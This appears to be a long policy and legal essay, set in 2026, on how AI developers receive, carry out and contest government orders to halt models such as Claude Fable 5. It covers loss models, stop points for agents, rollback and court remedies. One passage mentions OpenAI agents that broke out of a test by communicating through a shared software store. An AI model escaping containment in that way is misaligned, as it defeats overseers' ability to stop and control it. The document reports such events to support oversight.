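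Let q be the chance that an order is warranted, U the loss from an unwarranted halt, and H the loss from refusing a warranted one. A developer that reviews orders first also causes a loss D by delaying each warranted halt. It has a chance d of spotting an unwarranted order and a chance f of refusing a warranted one.

A developer that always obeys causes a loss only when the order is unwarranted, so its expected loss is (1 − q)U. A developer that reviews each order always delays the warranted ones and sometimes refuses them, which contributes q(D + fH) to its expected loss. It also carries out an unwarranted order whenever it fails to spot the problem, which adds (1 − q)(1 − d)U. The total expected loss from review is therefore q(D + fH) + (1 − q)(1 − d)U.

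Suppose that four in five orders are warranted (q = 0.8), that a wrongful halt causes 100 units of harm and that delaying a warranted one causes 2. A developer that reviews orders spots 60 per cent of the unwarranted ones and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the warranted ones. Always obeying then causes an expected harm of 0.2 × 100, or 20, per order. If refusing a warranted halt also causes 100 units of harm (H = 100), review causes 5.6 from warranted orders and 8 from unwarranted ones, or 13.6 in total, so it is the better policy. If H is 1,000, review causes 49.6 and is much worse. The two policies cause equal harm when H is 260.

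Anthropic and the government disagreed about the size of H in June 2026. If the jailbreak exposed only minor flaws that other models could also find, H was small and a review made sense. But if it unlocked a cyberweapon, H was so large that even a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing was too high.

A quick appeal changes the result more than a skilled developer does. Suppose the developer obeys immediately and an appeal cuts a wrongful halt from 18 days, the length of the Fable restriction, to five. If the loss is proportional to time, the loss from obedience falls from 20 to 20 × 5/18, or about 5.6, which is less than the loss from review at either value of H. A developer that reviews first and then complies could use the same appeal, so the table also includes that option. In the table's last row, only one order in five is warranted, and the developer spots 90 per cent of the unwarranted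 ones because they are more blatant.

| Situation | Obey | Review first | Obey, then quick appeal | Review first, then quick appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly sound orders, H = 100 | 20 | 13.6 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Mostly sound orders, H = 1,000 | 20 | 49.6 | 5.6 | 43.8 |
| Mostly unsound orders, H = 100 | 80 | 9.4 | 22.2 | 3.6 |

A developer should obey first when orders are mostly sound and a quick appeal is available, but if most orders are unsound, obedience does more than twice as much harm as review, even with the appeal. In the situation described in the first row, review is better than plain obedience unless about nine in ten orders are warranted. If a quick appeal is available either way, obedience is better once about seven in ten orders are warranted.

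But the appeal has to work. If it overturned only half of the unwarranted orders, the loss in the first row would be about 12.8 with obedience and about 10.7 with review followed by the same appeal. Giving developers no discretion is therefore much easier to defend if whoever hears the appeal is independent and competent as well as fast.

Milder orders also weaken the case for discretion, because a developer has little reason to spend days examining an order that does little harm if it is wrong. Rasser proposes graduated remedies, from a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak to an emergency order for an acute threat. If a milder order reduced the loss from a mistake from 100 to 20, the expected loss in the first row would be 4 from obeying, even without an appeal, and 7.2 from reviewing the order.

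### What the numbers leave out

The model averages all losses, which works badly for irreversible harm. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the export controls, accept that a model like Mythos could help a hostile actor attack fragile financial and infrastructure systems if its safeguards failed. If one refusal could lead to such a disaster, even a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly refusing might be too high. Some wrongful halts also do irreversible harm, because a successful appeal in the second week doesn't help a customer that went bankrupt in the first.

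The value of q is also fixed in the model, although officials can respond to the rule. If they know every developer will obey at once, weak orders become easier to issue and q may fall. Rasser would counter this by making an order lapse unless the government produces an independently validated finding by a deadline. That would give officials a reason to prepare their evidence without giving the developer a veto.

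Developers can also be strategic. The most capable AI systems are often both the most valuable to their owners and the most dangerous if misused, so a developer may be most tempted to refuse a warranted order when refusal would do the most harm. The model leaves this out, because it assumes that developers are equally likely to refuse such an order whatever is at stake.

The government and the developer may also make the same mistake. Officials and Anthropic both helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. If both sides rely on the same faulty test, the developer's review adds little. An outside reviewer should therefore run new tests instead of rereading the old ones.

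### What recorded incidents show

Perez found that nothing stopped the AI system in about 80 per cent of recorded incidents, which is some evidence on missed halts. Perez used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, which had 1,480 incidents going back to 2003, and developed the coding rules on 80 of them. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then read the database's summary and up to eight reports for each of the other 1,400 incidents and coded them without seeing each other's answers. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether someone could have stopped it.

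Perez settled their disagreements by reviewing some cases personally and applying rules fixed beforehand to the rest. Removing the 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental left 1,213. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them. In the other 241, private organisations such as developers stopped it 76 times, agencies or other executive bodies 58 times and courts 41 times. Platforms or cloud providers cut it off 34 times, and an automatic technical safeguard stopped it 32 times.

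Perez also asked why nobody had stopped the 972. In 340 cases, someone could have but did not. In another 506, the technology to stop the system existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require its use. Stopping the remaining 126 would have required technology that nobody had built. This suggests that most of the missed halts happened because nobody had the power to order a halt, not because developers defied orders. But it is weak evidence about defiance, because the study did not measure how often developers refused orders.

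The two coders, AI systems from rival companies, agreed on whether AI was central in 91 per cent of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80 per cent and on whether a stop was feasible in 60 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. Kappa tends to look low when most cases fall into one category, as they did here, but 60 per cent agreement on feasibility is also weak. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder and more serious incidents on which the coders had agreed and changed the answer in five, where both systems had evidently made the same mistake.

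The 80 per cent figure still holds up fairly well. Of the 677 incidents that both systems coded identically, 82.6 per cent had no stop. The split between missing authority and missing technology is much less reliable. The coding rules automatically treated deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, and Perez accepts that a reader could classify many of those cases as technical. For physical harms and AI agents, the missing element was usually technology.

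Some incidents without a stop also did not call for a halt. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child in a California shopping mall, caused minor bruising and continued its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez counted no stop because the harm was already over. Few people would say a regulator should have halted every robot of that type. The database also leaves out many dangers that someone averted quietly, which makes stops look rarer than they are.

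The study cannot measure wrongful halts, because an incident enters the database only if an AI system helped cause a harm or a near miss. Legion's losses, for example, would not qualify, because they came from the withdrawal of Fable rather than from anything Fable did.

The study therefore gives no estimate of q, the chance that a halt order is warranted. To estimate q, researchers would have to start from a list of halt orders instead of a list of harms, then find out what evidence supported each order and whether that evidence held up under independent testing. Urban and her colleagues did something similar with a sample of copyright notices. Halt orders are far rarer, so agencies would need to publish nearly all of them, including the ones they later withdrew.

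## Carrying out the halt: scope, sequence and safety

A developer obeying a halt order still has to decide how to carry it out, since the order rarely specifies every detail. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's order of 12 June 2026 named two models and a class of people. Anthropic's staff had to find every product, cloud platform and customer connection through which those people could reach the models, and close them all that evening.

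### Finding everything the order covers

Customers' software can reach a model without naming it, by asking for an alias such as "the latest model" or by using a router that picks a model for each request. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised affected companies to look for aliases, routing rules, test systems and outside services that might still pass requests to the suspended models. A developer has to search its own systems in the same way.

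Altered copies are harder to classify. Suppose a customer has fine-tuned the halted model (trained it further on the customer's own data) and sells the result under another name. If the danger comes from the model's abilities, the copy probably has them too, but if it comes from a weak filter, a copy behind a better filter may be safe.

The FTC dealt with a similar problem in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had trained face recognition on users' pictures without proper consent. As Perez recounts, the FTC ordered it to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" that data. An agency halting a model could use similar wording to cover derivatives. If the order doesn't mention them, the developer should ask quickly and list the copies it is leaving online, so that the agency can extend the order.

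The halt then has to reach resellers. Anthropic posted a notice of the suspension at 8:50 pm Eastern Time, according to IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). By 9:26 pm, AWS was telling customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). GitHub (2026) also suspended Fable throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, that day. Netlify, a web-hosting company that passes customers' requests on to AI models, did not post its notice until 4:25 am, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). Requests to Fable through Netlify were failing by then, so its customers may have lost access no later than other companies' customers, even though they were told later.

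The order presumably also shut out the British government testers who had examined Fable before its release and might have helped with a fix. A developer can ask the agency to exempt such people but should not exempt them itself.

### Choosing how much to switch off

A company ordered to suspend a model cannot just slow it down instead. But an agency may identify a danger and let the developer decide how to address it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents build in graded steps, from throttling and pausing an agent to isolating it and shutting it down. The businesses that use the agents would then choose the step that fits the severity of the problem.

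Throttling, which limits how many requests a customer can send, would hinder someone who needs thousands of attempts to break into a network, but not someone who needs a single answer. Disabling one capability, such as all security-related coding, keeps the rest of the service running, although a jailbreak may get round the block. Suspending accounts works if the developer knows who is causing the harm and can stop them from opening new accounts. Stopping inference is the surest option because it cuts off everyone, so nobody has to sort good requests from bad ones.

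A developer that is free to choose should use the mildest measure it can show to be effective. If it cannot show before the deadline that a milder measure works, it should stop inference and relax the restriction later.

### Six places to stop an agent

Stopping a chatbot is fairly simple because it does nothing once it stops answering. An agent is harder to stop because its model and the program that acts on the model's output often run on different companies' servers. Perez identifies six places where someone can intervene.

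| Place | Who usually controls it | What a stop there can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's provider | Instructions that the model has already issued |
| The program's connections to tools and services | The business using the agent | The program, which may retry, use another tool or find another route |
| The server running the program | That business or its cloud provider | The model, for everyone else; the program can also start again elsewhere |
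| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The program, with its latest instructions to other systems already sent |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips already in use, because export controls govern who acquires them, not how they run |
| The power supply | A utility or data centre | Everything the agent has set in motion elsewhere; the cut may also damage the logs |

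The developer usually controls only two of these places, the model's output and the servers the model runs on. If the developer stops the model, the agent's program may switch to another company's model and carry on. That may be acceptable if the agency is worried about a particular model's hacking ability, but not if the agent itself is doing the damage.

When an agent misbehaves, it makes sense to cut its connections to tools first. This prevents most new effects and leaves the agent able to report what it has already done. The business using the agent can do this without interrupting anyone else's service. An order addressed only to the developer would leave that business out, so an agency should find out who controls the connections before issuing one.

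The list of places isn't complete. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July 2026 communicated through a shared store of software components, so closing that store would have been another way to intervene. Perez found no law or other instrument that provides for a halt at several places at once.

### An agent cut off halfway through its work

Suppose a medical-supply company uses an agent to keep its warehouse stocked. The usual supplier is running late with 500 boxes of gloves, so the agent cancels that order and notes this in the company's records. It then orders 500 boxes from a second supplier and schedules a payment for midnight. The developer halts the model before the agent can record the new order.

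The halt does not affect the new order or the payment, because both are now in other companies' systems. But the records wrongly show no gloves on the way. If the agent's program switches to an older model, that model will read the records and may order another 500 boxes.

According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), retrying an action is safe only if there is evidence that it did not happen the first time, or if doing it twice has no further effect. The company could meet the second condition by giving each order a unique number and having suppliers reject duplicates.

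Restoring that morning's backup would not help, because the records would then show the original order as active even though the first supplier has cancelled it. The same paper describes ACRFence, a prototype that logs irreversible effects so that an agent restored to an earlier state does not blindly repeat them.

The remaining option is compensation, which means taking a new action to offset the old one. The company could cancel the second order and ask the first supplier to reinstate the original. But the second supplier may already have shipped the gloves, and the first may have sold its stock to someone else. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) counts an agent's run as reliable only if it leaves no unintended side effects, whatever the outcome, and few agents could meet that standard in this example.

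Research on undoing agents' actions is thin. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found that only 27 offered any way to roll back what an agent had done, and that methods for reversing outside effects such as payments were rarer still. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that the labels in MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools, can mark a tool as read-only or destructive but can't specify how to reverse an action, who may do so, what it would cost or how long reversal remains possible.

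The Singapore Consensus assigns the job of reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment where it runs. In the example, that is the supply company or the platform hosting its agent. The developer has no access to the suppliers' systems and may not know about the order.

The developer can still make the clean-up easier by sending an error message that identifies the halt as deliberate, so that an agent's program can stop retrying and alert a person. The program should stop when it loses access to its model, unless someone has approved a replacement. British railways once had a similar rule for drivers who ran over a detonator, a small charge that railway staff placed on the track as a warning. According to Perez, a driver who heard the explosion and then saw no further signal had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

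An agency can also allow a short time to wind down. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it let planes already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing". An agency halting a model could give each agent five minutes to save a list of unfinished actions, unless the agents were causing the harm. If the order applies at once, a developer should not take those five minutes without permission. In June, running sessions with Fable and Mythos were due to end immediately, according to a summary of VentureBeat's *Anthropic blocks all public access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

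### Warnings, records and proof

People who don't know what is happening may do something dangerous even if the stop works. In 2013, a carriage on a London Underground train at Holland Park station filled with smoke, and passengers pulled the alarm. Nobody told them that the driver had received the alarm, and the doors stayed shut. About thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track. A developer's customers are in less danger, but they may also improvise if their software suddenly fails, for example by sending confidential data to whichever other model they can find.

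A useful notice would name the halted models, give the time of the halt and explain what happens to new requests. But if the developer published it early, anyone hoping to exploit a jailbreak would rush to use it before the deadline. The developer could publish the notice when the halt begins and privately phone hospitals and other critical customers beforehand, if the order allows it.

The developer also needs to preserve the model's weights, safeguard settings and activity logs. It may need the weights to restore the service, and both the developer and the government may need the logs to argue about whether the halt was justified. Anthropic kept customers' Fable data for 30 days, so in a longer dispute some of the evidence would have been lost unless someone suspended deletion. Keeping conversations longer reduces customers' privacy, so the developer should keep only what is relevant to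 the dispute. Greenberg Traurig suggests that customers keep their own record of when they lost access and which model they used instead.

Outsiders can check part of the halt. thinkBOLD's *Claude Fable 5 Status* tested access every five minutes through Anthropic's interface and through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models. But a failed request shows only that one route is closed, and the model could still be running for employees or a private customer.

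The developer would have to supply the rest of the proof. Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. But Perez notes that an outsider cannot easily confirm that every copy of a model has been deleted. A temporary halt is easier to verify, because the agency can ask for server records showing that the model produced no output after a certain time. The developer should also get written confirmation from each reseller.

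### When stopping causes harm

A sudden stop can be dangerous. A chemical reactor may explode if someone cuts its power without first dealing with the heat and pressure inside. Machinery standards therefore distinguish between cutting power immediately and first bringing the machine to a controlled stop. Even when an American court halts a workplace because of imminent danger, the law lets people stay to shut it down "in a safe and orderly manner".

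The closest equivalent in AI is a customer whose own work becomes unsafe without the model. In a hospital that uses the model to sort patients' messages, a halt could leave someone with chest pain waiting for hours. A water company might use an agent to allocate electricity between pumps, and switching off the agent will not by itself restart a pump it has stopped.

A developer can delay the halt for such a customer only if it knows the customer exists. It could ask businesses to register critical uses in advance, with a phone number and a plan for working without the model. Cloud platforms would have to do the same for customers the developer never sees. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an interruption, such as sorting emergency patients or authorising payments. That seems fair, because the hospital knows what its patients need,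 and its model could also fail for reasons unrelated to the government.

Many customers will want to switch to an older model. Cosmic, which sells content-management software, says in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it automatically moved every agent that used Fable to Claude Opus 4.8, and that its customers had no downtime. But an older model may make different mistakes, which matters far more in a hospital than in drafting web pages. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check data-handling rules, promises to customers and testing requirements before they switch. A critical service should make these checks before any halt, or have people ready to take over the work.

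The choice of fallback model can also affect whether a halt reduces the danger. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 could find the same software flaws that Fable had found, according to Amazon's report. If so, moving everyone to Opus complied with the order but did little about the danger that had apparently prompted it. An agency worried about a particular ability should therefore ask which model customers will use next.

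A system also has to stay safe after it is stopped. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope about seven miles above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept pressurized. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions, and the air pressure slowly leaked away. The train rolled into the town, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people.

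The firefighters dealt with the visible danger, but they also switched off something that was holding the train in place. A company could make the same mistake with a model that supervises other software. If it uses Fable to review payments proposed by a cheaper agent, a badly designed program might let the payments through without review after the halt. Before stopping a model, the developer should warn customers to check which of their systems rely on it for safety. Those systems should block risky actions when the model is unavailable.

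Canadian regulators later ordered railways to secure the cabs of unattended locomotives and remove their reversers, the handles that set the direction of travel. For an AI agent, the equivalent step is revoking its passwords and digital keys. Otherwise they still work after the model stops, and another program or an intruder could use them. The developer must also keep guarding the halted model's weights, which may be difficult if the order bars some of its security staff from accessing them.

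### Sorting users by nationality

Anthropic could not filter users by nationality in June because the information it had about them did not include their nationality. An internet address gives only a rough location, and a payment card shows little more. Many people also use Claude through another company's software, so Anthropic may never learn who they are.

Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch*, a law firm's commentary, argues that Anthropic's privacy-friendly choice not to collect nationality left it with no narrower option. That was true that evening, but to avoid the problem, Anthropic would have had to collect identity documents from a vast number of people beforehand, in case a government issued this kind of order.

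The documents would not always establish a user's status either. A foreign passport doesn't show whether its holder is a lawful permanent resident of the United States, and an ordinary driving licence doesn't prove citizenship. The company would also hold documents that criminals would want to steal. In 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, collected mainly to check their ages. A chatbot's users have even more to lose, because the company could link their names to their questions about health, politics or immigration status.

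There are less intrusive ways to check. An independent service could examine the document and tell the developer only whether the person qualifies. Business customers could certify which employees may use the model, as defence contractors already do for other controlled technology. Certification would have suited Mythos better than Fable, because Mythos had few customers.

Developers should not collect everyone's nationality just to prepare for a halt. An agency should use nationality only if it can explain why the account's country or a list of suspect organisations would not work.

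### Orders that reach beyond the border

Courts disagree about whether one country can make an internet company act worldwide. Perez contrasts a Canadian case with a European one.

In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), a Canadian technology firm accused a former distributor of selling the firm's designs as its own. The distributor left the province and kept selling online in defiance of court orders. Google removed hundreds of the distributor's pages from google.ca, but the distributor moved the material to new pages, and buyers abroad could still find it. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order to remove the distributor's websites from Google's results worldwide, because an order limited to Canada would not have prevented the harm. The court allowed Google to ask for a change if complying would break another country's law. A US court ruled later that year that the order was unenforceable in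 the United States, but a Canadian judge refused to change the order.

In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), the French privacy regulator wanted Google to remove links worldwide when it granted requests under the right recognised in *Google Spain*. The EU's highest court held that EU law did not require this. Google had to remove the links from the versions of its search engine for all EU countries and seriously discourage people there from using other versions to find them. The court noted that other countries strike a different balance between privacy and access to information. It did not forbid national authorities from ordering worldwide removal under their own law.

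Whether a halt should be local or worldwide can depend on the danger. If a model helps people hack power stations, attackers abroad could still use it against the country, so a local block would achieve little. If a regulator objects to how a company handles the data of the country's citizens, a local block can protect them without depriving anyone else of the service. A developer should not assume that an order applies worldwide unless the agency says so, but it should tell the agency if a local halt would leave the danger in place.

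### Who did the blocking in Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia

In practice, most national measures against chatbots have been local, and the companies that carried them out varied.

| Measure | Who restricted access | What remained available |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | OpenAI | ChatGPT, to people who disguised their location |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | The app left Apple's and Google's Italian stores | The website, at least at first, and downloadable models |
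| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | Internet providers, on government instructions | Grok through the X platform, and to people who got round the block |

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. The authority didn't order a shutdown, but OpenAI could hardly run ChatGPT without processing its users' data, so it blocked access from Italy and refunded recent subscribers. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that use of tools for bypassing censorship rose significantly after the ban. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

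The same authority had less success with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in January 2025. When the authority questioned it, DeepSeek said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could reportedly still use the website. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main models, so anyone in Italy could run them without sending data to China.

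In January 2026 people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexual images of real women and children without consent. Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to xAI and its sister company X, and found their response inadequate because it relied mainly on users to report abuse. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Internet providers carried out the blocks, but some people bypassed them easily, and Grok still worked inside X, which neither country blocked. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised stronger safeguards.

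A developer can block more precisely than an internet provider because it sees accounts and individual requests. xAI could, for example, have disabled Grok's image editing in Malaysia and left the rest of the chatbot available. Internet providers generally see only which service a customer is contacting. A government can use them when the developer refuses to cooperate, but they can only keep local people from reaching the model. Their block would not have stopped an agent that someone in Malaysia had already started on a server abroad.

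### Orders to change a model

When an agency has a model modified, someone must specify the change, someone must test it, and both sides need to know when the work is finished.

Regulators can give specific instructions without designing the product. About two weeks after its first order, the Italian authority gave OpenAI a list of changes, most of them due by 30 April 2023. OpenAI had to publish a clearer privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask Italian users to confirm their age. It had until the end of September to introduce a stronger age check. These instructions were clear, but most of them concerned forms and notices. An agency that wants a model to stop helping hackers would find it harder to prescribe a solution, because researchers may not know which one will work.

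In that case, the agency should define the dangerous behaviour and the developer should choose how to prevent it. The developer can often find a solution that disrupts other users less, but others should test it too. In June, the Commerce Department's testing centre also examined Anthropic's new safeguard. Outside testers should try rewordings of the original attack as well as the exact prompt, and measure how many harmless requests the change blocks.

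A recall of Tesla cars shows why installing a software update is not enough. In December 2023, American regulators announced a recall of about two million Teslas because the cars did not do enough to keep drivers attentive while Autopilot was steering. Tesla sent out an update with more warnings and restrictions, and the cars stayed in use. Four months later, the regulators began investigating whether the update worked, because updated cars had continued to crash.

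The FAA was stricter about the 737 MAX. It specified the corrections, including new software, and required airlines to complete them on each plane "before further flight". Pilots also needed new training, because the danger came from how the software, a sensor and the crew interacted. Similarly, a safer model may not be enough if the customer's program gives it access to systems it doesn't need.

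A modification should count as done when the new version has passed the agreed test and has replaced the old one everywhere, including on resellers' platforms. If someone later breaks the new safeguard, the agency can issue another order, but the developer has not necessarily disobeyed the first. The developer should repeat the test whenever it retrains the model or changes its filters, since either could accidentally undo the fix.

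## Contesting a halt and returning a system to service

Once a system is off, its developer can challenge the order, repair the system until the agency is satisfied, or do both. After the June 2026 order, Anthropic repaired Fable 5 and negotiated, while a customer, rather than Anthropic, went to court.

### Obeying an order while challenging it

American law is strictest about orders from judges. Under the collateral bar rule, someone who disobeys an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) can't avoid punishment by proving later that the injunction was unlawful. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967).

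In April 1963, an Alabama judge barred civil rights leaders, including Martin Luther King Jr., from marching in Birmingham without a permit. Some of them called the order "raw tyranny" at a press conference and announced that they would disobey it. Protesters marched on Good Friday and Easter Sunday without first asking a court to lift the order. Eight people each received five days in jail and a $50 fine. The Supreme Court upheld the sentences five to four. It accepted that the injunction and the city's parade ordinance raised substantial constitutional questions, but held that the marchers should have taken those questions to a court before they marched.

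The Supreme Court said that the injunction was not "transparently invalid", and that the case would have been different if the marchers had gone to court and met with "delay or frustration". Harvard's *Legal Theory* objects that nobody seriously doubted that going to court would have been futile. A city commissioner had already answered a request for a permit with "I will picket you over to the City Jail". Two years later, the Court overturned one marcher's separate conviction for parading without a permit on the same Good Friday, because the ordinance was unconstitutional. The marcher, Fred Shuttlesworth, could use the ordinance's invalidity as a defense to that charge, but he could not defend himself for disobeying the injunction on the ground that it was invalid.

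If a judge orders a halt, a developer has to keep the system off until a judge lifts the order, however bad the order is.

The rule is looser for agency orders such as Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter. A developer that ignores such an order can often defend itself by arguing that the agency had no power to issue it. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that a judge in an enforcement case normally decides independently whether the agency has read its statute correctly. Congress can take this defence away, as it did for wartime price controls in the 1940s.

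But using it stakes the company's survival on winning, since Anthropic would have learned whether Lutnick's letter was valid only after committing possibly thousands of violations.

The Supreme Court considered the risk of breaking a law to test it in *Ex parte Young* (1908). Minnesota had cut railway fares and made it a crime to charge more, with up to five years in prison for railway staff. No ticket agent would risk that to challenge the law. The Court held that the penalties were unconstitutional because they were heavy enough to deter anyone from testing the law, which had the same effect as a ban on going to court. It let the challenge proceed before anyone had broken the law.

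Later courts have applied this narrowly. In *Thunder Basin Coal v. Reich* (1994), the Supreme Court suggested that the problem arises when obeying is very burdensome and the penalties are strong enough to deter a challenge. A halt order easily meets both conditions. But a company that can get a prompt hearing while obeying doesn't need to risk the penalties, so heavy penalties are acceptable only if such a hearing is available.

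### Where a developer can take its objections

Export-control law gives developers limited means of challenging a halt in court. Most people who challenge a federal agency rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside unlawful decisions. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), for example, an Idaho couple facing penalties of up to $75,000 a day over an alleged wetland could sue under the act without waiting for the agency to enforce its order. But Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the act's judicial review provisions, in the U.S. Code section titled *Administrative procedure*.

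A developer can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside their powers. Judges seldom accept the second argument, which the Supreme Court compared in 2025 to a "Hail Mary pass", the desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

A book from the National Academies Press describes a similar gap under the previous export statute, which made court review of a penalty far easier to get than review of a purely administrative decision. The current statute still guarantees a formal hearing before the department imposes a civil penalty. A company that disobeys an order may therefore get a better hearing than one that obeys it, though the government should want the opposite.

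The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* also provides for an internal appeal. Anyone "directly and adversely affected" by a bureau decision has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary who runs the bureau. The order remains in force unless the Under Secretary grants a stay. The Under Secretary must decide within a "reasonable time", and the decision is final. In June 2026 the Under Secretary was Jeffrey Kessler, so Anthropic would have been asking him to overrule his boss, the Commerce Secretary, who had signed the letter.

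One advantage of an appeal was that the Under Secretary must give written reasons, which Lutnick had not done. But "reasonable time" sets no fixed deadline. The Interior Department's appeal rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General provisions*, at least require a ruling on a stay within 45 days after the time for appealing runs out. Even that would have been too slow for Anthropic, whose models were back in service before its own 45 days to file an appeal had expired.

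### Persuading a judge to suspend the order

A developer that gets into court usually needs a quick temporary ruling, since a final judgment can take years. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the challenger must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Perez notes that the Supreme Court found a "possibility" of irreparable harm too lenient a standard. Courts use nearly the same test for a stay.

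*Winter* is a discouraging precedent for AI developers. Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's sonar training off California because it could injure whales. The Supreme Court lifted the disputed restrictions, reasoning that even if the whales would suffer irreparable harm, the Navy's need for realistic training mattered more. A judge who hears that a model might help foreign spies will probably give officials similar latitude.

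Anthropic had a decent argument on the law, because the letter's legal basis was doubtful for ordinary users. Irreparable harm would have been harder to show. Judges generally don't count lost money as irreparable harm, and the federal appeals court in Washington makes an exception mainly for losses that threaten a business's survival. According to a legal-news report carried by Xira, Judge Leon refused temporary relief to Alexi, a legal-technology firm that had lost access to another company's data, because its harm was "primarily economic". Anthropic, valued at $965 billion, could hardly have claimed that 18 days without Fable threatened its survival, though a small customer might have had a better chance with that argument.

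A judge can suspend part of a halt and leave the rest in place. Anthropic could have asked for a stay covering only its own foreign engineers and a list of vetted customers. That would have been a modest request, and Commerce agreed to much the same thing two weeks after the letter.

### When the evidence is classified

The bureau's rules allow the government to give classified evidence to a reviewing judge without showing it to the company. This protects sources, but it keeps the evidence from the party most likely to notice a flaw in it. A judge who watches a recording of Fable writing exploit code will be alarmed, but only someone who knows the field is likely to ask whether weaker models can write the same code.

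*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) offers a partial remedy. The President had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, even though the case concerned national security.

For AI, that could cover most of what a developer needs. The prompts that get around a safeguard and the model's answers are rarely state secrets, although the agency may have to keep secret how it learned that a hostile group was using them. The agency could give the developer the technical demonstration and show the intelligence only to the judge, or to lawyers with security clearances. In June, secrecy was a poor excuse for withholding the demonstration, because the demonstration came from Amazon and Anthropic was able to show Amazon's report to an outside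 reviewer.

### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic sued the government within ten days of the Pentagon labelling it a supply-chain risk, filing two lawsuits on 9 March 2026 (Adamson, 2026, *Anthropic and Law Firms That Fought Back Against Trump Administration Got Rewarded*), but it did not sue over the June order.

Its customers could not make that decision for it, but they could sue on their own behalf. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, did so on 23 June in the federal trial court in Washington. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company asked the court to cancel the directive and planned to seek an injunction while the case was pending. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, so Lutnick's letter covered them.

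To sue in a federal court, Legion had to show that the government had injured it and that a ruling could help. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable. Legion also had to answer the objection that Anthropic, not the government, had switched the model off. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes Legion's reply that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had obeyed under threat of penalties. That reply is convincing for the Canadian developers but a little weaker for Legion's American staff, whom Anthropic cut off only because it could not separate American users from others.

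Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion probably chose the word "existential" deliberately, since the Washington courts make an exception for threats to a company's survival. A sceptical judge might have pointed out that Legion could still use Anthropic's older models.

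Anthropic was not a party to the lawsuit. When asked about it, the company said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter quickly. Government lawyers could have quoted that in court, because it is harder for a customer to claim an emergency when its supplier is thanking the government.

No judge ruled on these issues. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case "was never just about Legion" but about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process.

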